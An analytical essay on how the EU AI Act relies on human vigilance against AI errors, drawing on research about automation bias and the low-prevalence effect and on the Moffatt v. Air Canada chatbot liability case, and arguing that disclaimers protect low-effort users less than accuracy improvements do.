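The European Union's AI Act relies on people's vigilance in at least three of its articles. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include some of those used in hiring and lending. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on AI output. This works like a general warning, since a clerk can know about automation bias without knowing which recommendation is wrong.

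*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on the companies that supply AI systems, and so not doing enough to address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can explain automation bias in a manual, but the employer decides how many claims a clerk has to approve. A clerk who has to approve 200 claims a day can't spend five minutes examining each one, because that would take nearly 17 hours.

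Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff were AI literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy for any individual. According to the preamble, a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden small ones in particular. The German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, confirms that the law prescribes no standard training or certificates. An employer could apparently comply with a course that works only for the staff who pay attention.

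The same regulation postponed Article 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers ordinary chatbot users. The text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, but not that the system makes mistakes. Companies can omit the notice if the AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard that low-effort users are unlikely to meet. In *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission expects the notice to help people "calibrate their trust". In the flattery experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng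 and colleagues, a label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on trust.

### The argument against relying on vigilance

The argument that such oversight fails low-effort users has four premises:

1. Protection depends on how much effort the user makes.
2. Some people lastingly make less effort than others.
3. Warnings don't make low-effort users try harder.
4. Nothing else catches the errors they miss.

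If all four premises are true, low-effort users will keep missing errors that other people catch, and the design is at fault. The evidence is much better for some premises than for others.

### Effort when errors are rare

Research on older kinds of automation, such as aircraft systems, strongly supports the idea that protection depends on effort. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than one should and missing a failure as a result. In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

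People are more likely to become complacent when a system is highly reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the system failed more often. But even with an unreliable system, they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand.

In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a related problem called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Targets appear in well under 1% of cancer screenings and airport bag checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). That paper analyses the effect as a shift in the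 response criterion, which would mean that people who seldom find anything become more willing to decide that nothing is there.

Lapses of attention may explain many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for rare (10%) or common (50%) targets. As the title indicates, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

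These results suggest that users will catch a smaller share of AI errors as systems improve, but they don't suggest that improvement is harmful. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, people who looked at 10,000 displays would miss 350 targets if 5,000 of the displays contained one, but only 30 if 100 did.

Checking AI answers also differs from visual search in ways that probably make it harder. People in a search experiment know what the target looks like and that their job is to find it. A chatbot user is usually trying to finish another task and can't recognize a wrong date by how it looks.

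Even so, effort is often not enough, since people who opened more websites in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues were no more accurate.

Making little effort can also be sensible. Suppose a chatbot is right 99% of the time and checking an answer takes three minutes. Finding one error then takes five hours on average, even if the checks never miss one, which is far too long for most everyday questions. By definition, a person who rarely checks is complacent only if they ought to check more often. It can therefore be reasonable for low-effort users to miss some errors in exchange for the time they save.

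This defence is weaker for the clerk, who saves time by skipping checks that protect the claimant. If a wrong refusal costs a family a month's rent, five hours of checking may be well worth it, but the clerk has little personal reason to do it.

### Person or situation

Need for cognition (NFC) changes little over time, and most of the people Yazan and colleagues observed either always checked or never did. Research outside AI also points to lasting differences between people. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that some people are predictably better than others at finding rare targets. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* presents a questionnaire meant to identify people prone to complacency.

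It is less clear that people who make little effort have a low need for cognition. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people with a high need for cognition copied more of the ordinary AI's wrong suggestions than people with a low one did. Yet Ibrahim and colleagues, in their paper on measuring overreliance, cite this experiment when they state that people with a low need for cognition are more likely to overrely.

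The main objection is that circumstances may matter more than character. Competing tasks reduce care, and payment with feedback increased it in Shaw and Nave's third study. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people also found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, though a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

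Ibrahim and colleagues add that people have limited time and mental capacity, so even someone who isn't inclined to trust an AI may rely on it when a task demands more than they can process.

Who is harmed by missed errors depends on whether effort varies by person or by situation. Suppose 100 users each receive 50 wrong answers, they check one in five overall, and every check catches the error. If everyone checks a fifth of the time, depending on the situation, each user misses 40 errors. If 20 users always check and 80 never do, the 20 miss none and the 80 miss all 50. Users miss 4,000 errors in both cases, but in the second, the same 80 people miss all of them.

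Circumstances can last as long as traits, though. Someone who works two jobs may be in a hurry for years, and a design that fails people in a hurry would fail that person repeatedly, regardless of their need for cognition. The burden would therefore still be uneven if situations matter more than traits, but the remedy would be different, because an employer can reduce a workload but can't change anyone's need for cognition.

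### Whether warnings and training reach low-effort users

The claim that warnings don't make low-effort users try harder has the weakest support. The best direct evidence is the Korean forewarning experiment, which was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit for people who dislike effortful thinking.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* offers broader support. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, in beginners or in experts. They could still reduce it, though, and warned participants in several chatbot experiments did accept somewhat fewer wrong answers. The review's summary also doesn't cover people who dislike thinking. Its conclusion is a reason to distrust vigilance in general, but it doesn't show that low-effort users lose out more than others.

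A weaker premise, that warnings help low-effort users less than they help other people, is easier to defend. But it supports only the weaker conclusion that oversight through vigilance would protect these users less well than others, not that it would fail them altogether.

Another objection is that trained overseers differ from consumers. The airport screeners in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* had passed a selection process and a certification exam, and EU rules require them to train and take a test every six months. They detected more than beginners did. A diagnostic aid improved the beginners' detection, but not to the screeners' level, and it did not change the screeners' detection rates. The screeners seem to have kept using their own judgement, although they followed the aid more readily than beginners did.

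*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the low-prevalence effect has been hard to reduce and that even trained radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible to it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and tell people whether they had found them. This also produced more false alarms, which in a benefits office would mean more challenges to correct recommendations.

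An employer could copy the method by giving clerks batches of claims with planted errors and telling them afterwards what they had missed. The batches would also show which clerks approve everything. A chatbot company can't easily do the same, because it would have to mislead its customers on purpose. The argument against relying on vigilance is therefore stronger for consumers than for clerks, if the employer runs such tests.

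### Removing, guarding and warning

Safety engineers usually treat a warning as the last resort. They first try to remove a hazard, then guard people against what they can't remove, and use warnings for what remains. A guard on a saw protects even someone who is tired or hasn't read the warning.

| Measure | On a saw | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Replace the saw with a tool that has no exposed blade | Make fewer errors, or withhold doubtful answers |
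| Guard against it | Cover the blade | Check citations automatically, or have an expert review answers before users see them |
| Warn about it | Add a sticker | Add a disclaimer |

Blanchard and colleagues similarly distinguish measures that improve the answer from measures that change how the user responds to it. Their first group includes retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system bases its answers on a checked collection of documents, and human review of some answers before they reach the user. Both can protect people who would never check an answer themselves.

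The comparison with a saw is limited because a guard covers the blade without having to predict which cut will injure someone, whereas an automatic filter has to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is the original problem. A human reviewer also has to be vigilant, but review at least moves the work from a customer who may not want it to someone whose job it is.

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act is meant to provide other safeguards against the errors that low-effort users miss. Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management and accuracy. If companies treat oversight as a replacement for those requirements, there may be nothing else to catch these errors. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight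 needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before the organisation acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If two people each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors will get past both.

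Their misses may well be related, because the same convincing match can mislead both. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Having two people search together was also among the methods that failed in the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. The Act sensibly requires the two people to verify separately, but both can still miss an error that looks right to everyone.

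A person who uses a chatbot at home rarely has anyone else to check its answers. Some errors still come to light, as when faulty code fails to run or a pharmacist questions a dangerous dose. But an invented birthday in a family history could go unnoticed for decades. The premise that only the user's vigilance catches errors is therefore false in general. It is often true, though, of plausible factual errors in private use, which are the errors that disclaimers mainly concern.

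### A warning that helps everyone and widens the gap

Public-health researchers have long worried about intervention-generated inequality, which arises when a measure helps better-placed groups more than others. Advice to take folic acid before pregnancy helps people who hear it, remember it and buy the tablets. Adding folic acid to flour also helps people who do none of these things. Similarly, a disclaimer about AI errors helps users who read it and check the chatbot's answers, while making the chatbot more accurate also helps users who don't.

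In an invented example, a chatbot gives 5,000 wrong answers, half of them to a high-effort group and half to a low-effort group. Each group catches 20% of the errors. A warning then raises the high-effort group's rate to 50% and the low-effort group's to 22%. The table compares the warning with halving the number of errors, assuming both groups still catch 20%.

| | High-effort group misses | Low-effort group misses | Total missed | Low-effort group's share |
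|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| Warning | 1,250 | 1,950 | 3,200 | 61% |
| Half as many errors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Both | 625 | 975 | 1,600 | 61% |

The warning prevents 800 missed errors, 750 in the high-effort group and 50 in the low-effort group. Both groups are better off, but the low-effort group now misses 700 more errors than the high-effort group, whereas the two missed the same number before.

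The gap is a poor reason to remove the warning. Removing it would restore equality by making both groups miss more errors, with the low-effort group missing 2,000 instead of 1,950. Someone who cares most about the worst-off should therefore prefer to keep the warning, even if it helps other people much more.

A gap matters in itself when people compete. If two applicants use chatbots to prepare for the same job interview and only one catches an error, that person's chances improve at the other's expense. Low-effort users could therefore end up worse off even though they miss slightly fewer errors than before.

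Whether everyone gains also depends on how many right answers the warning leads users to reject. Suppose the 5,000 wrong answers were 5% of 100,000, so that each group also received 47,500 right ones. If the warning made the low-effort group reject one more right answer in every 950, the group would lose as many right answers as it avoided errors. The high-effort group would reach that point only if it rejected about 15 times as many. No experiment so far could detect a change as small as one in 950, so a warning with a tiny benefit for low-effort users could easily do them net harm without anyone noticing.

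A better objection to the warning is that something else might have helped more. For the two groups together, the warning helps as much as cutting the number of errors by 20%, but for the low-effort group alone, it helps only as much as a 2.5% cut. Halving the errors helps both groups more than the warning does.

Halving the errors would leave fewer missed than the warning does, even though people might catch a smaller share of errors when there are fewer of them (the low-prevalence effect). If everyone stopped checking after the errors were halved, they would miss 2,500, compared with 3,200 with the warning. The high-effort group would miss 1,250, the same number as with the warning, and would save all the time it had spent on checking.

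Halving the errors costs much more than adding a line of text, and a company may not know how to do it. More accurate models don't always lead to better decisions, either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a medical experiment in which members of the public used leading chatbots to work out what condition a patient might have. The participants identified relevant conditions less often than the chatbots did alone, and no more often than people who used their ordinary sources. Users can lose some of the benefit of a better model in the conversation, for instance by leaving out a symptom.

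A company can warn users about errors while also working on accuracy, so a warning fails low-effort users mainly when it replaces something better. A disclaimer helps these users a little, but if a firm stops working on accuracy because it has posted one, they are hardly better off than before.

### Who pays when a user is misled

A disclaimer can also affect who pays for an error. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 in total and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy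 didn't allow applications after travel.

The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, as Air Canada pointed out, so a careful customer could have found the error with one click. The airline also suggested, in the tribunal's reading, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

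The decision doesn't settle whether a user who had seen a warning could still win. It mentions no disclaimer about errors, and the airline's defence based on its contract terms failed because the airline never produced those terms. Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, and a company could argue that relying on an answer marked "check important info" is not. A tribunal might reply that a company can't offer a chatbot to answer customers' questions and then expect them to disregard its answers. The case is also a weak precedent. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases.

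Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclosing the risk of error gives organisations only limited protection from liability. They also note that courts have punished lawyers for filing invented citations, treating these as failures to verify rather than excusable faults of a tool. These outcomes are consistent if responsibility falls on whoever's job it is to get the information right. When a clerk makes a mistake, some responsibility may fall on the employer. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. It advises organisations to keep records of their training, although such records don't show that the training worked.

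A common principle in the economics of law is that whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should bear the loss. Air Canada could correct its chatbot once, while 10,000 customers who each spent two minutes checking the same answer would spend over 330 hours in total. The result is less clear for a general chatbot, because its maker can't review every possible answer in advance, while a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes.

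If a disclaimer did shift the cost of missed errors to users, low-effort users would be worse off. In the invented example, suppose the company had to compensate people for every error they missed unless it had warned them. Before the warning, the low-effort group would miss 2,000 errors and receive compensation for all of them. After it, the group would miss 1,950 and receive nothing.

In practice, few people would claim compensation. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, exchanged emails with the airline for months and argued the case without a lawyer, for about $650. Someone who won't click a link to check a fare is unlikely to do that, so compensation also goes mainly to people who make an effort. Liability can still help the others if it leads the company to fix the error, because a corrected answer would protect every later customer, including those who never check. When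 Moffatt complained, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.
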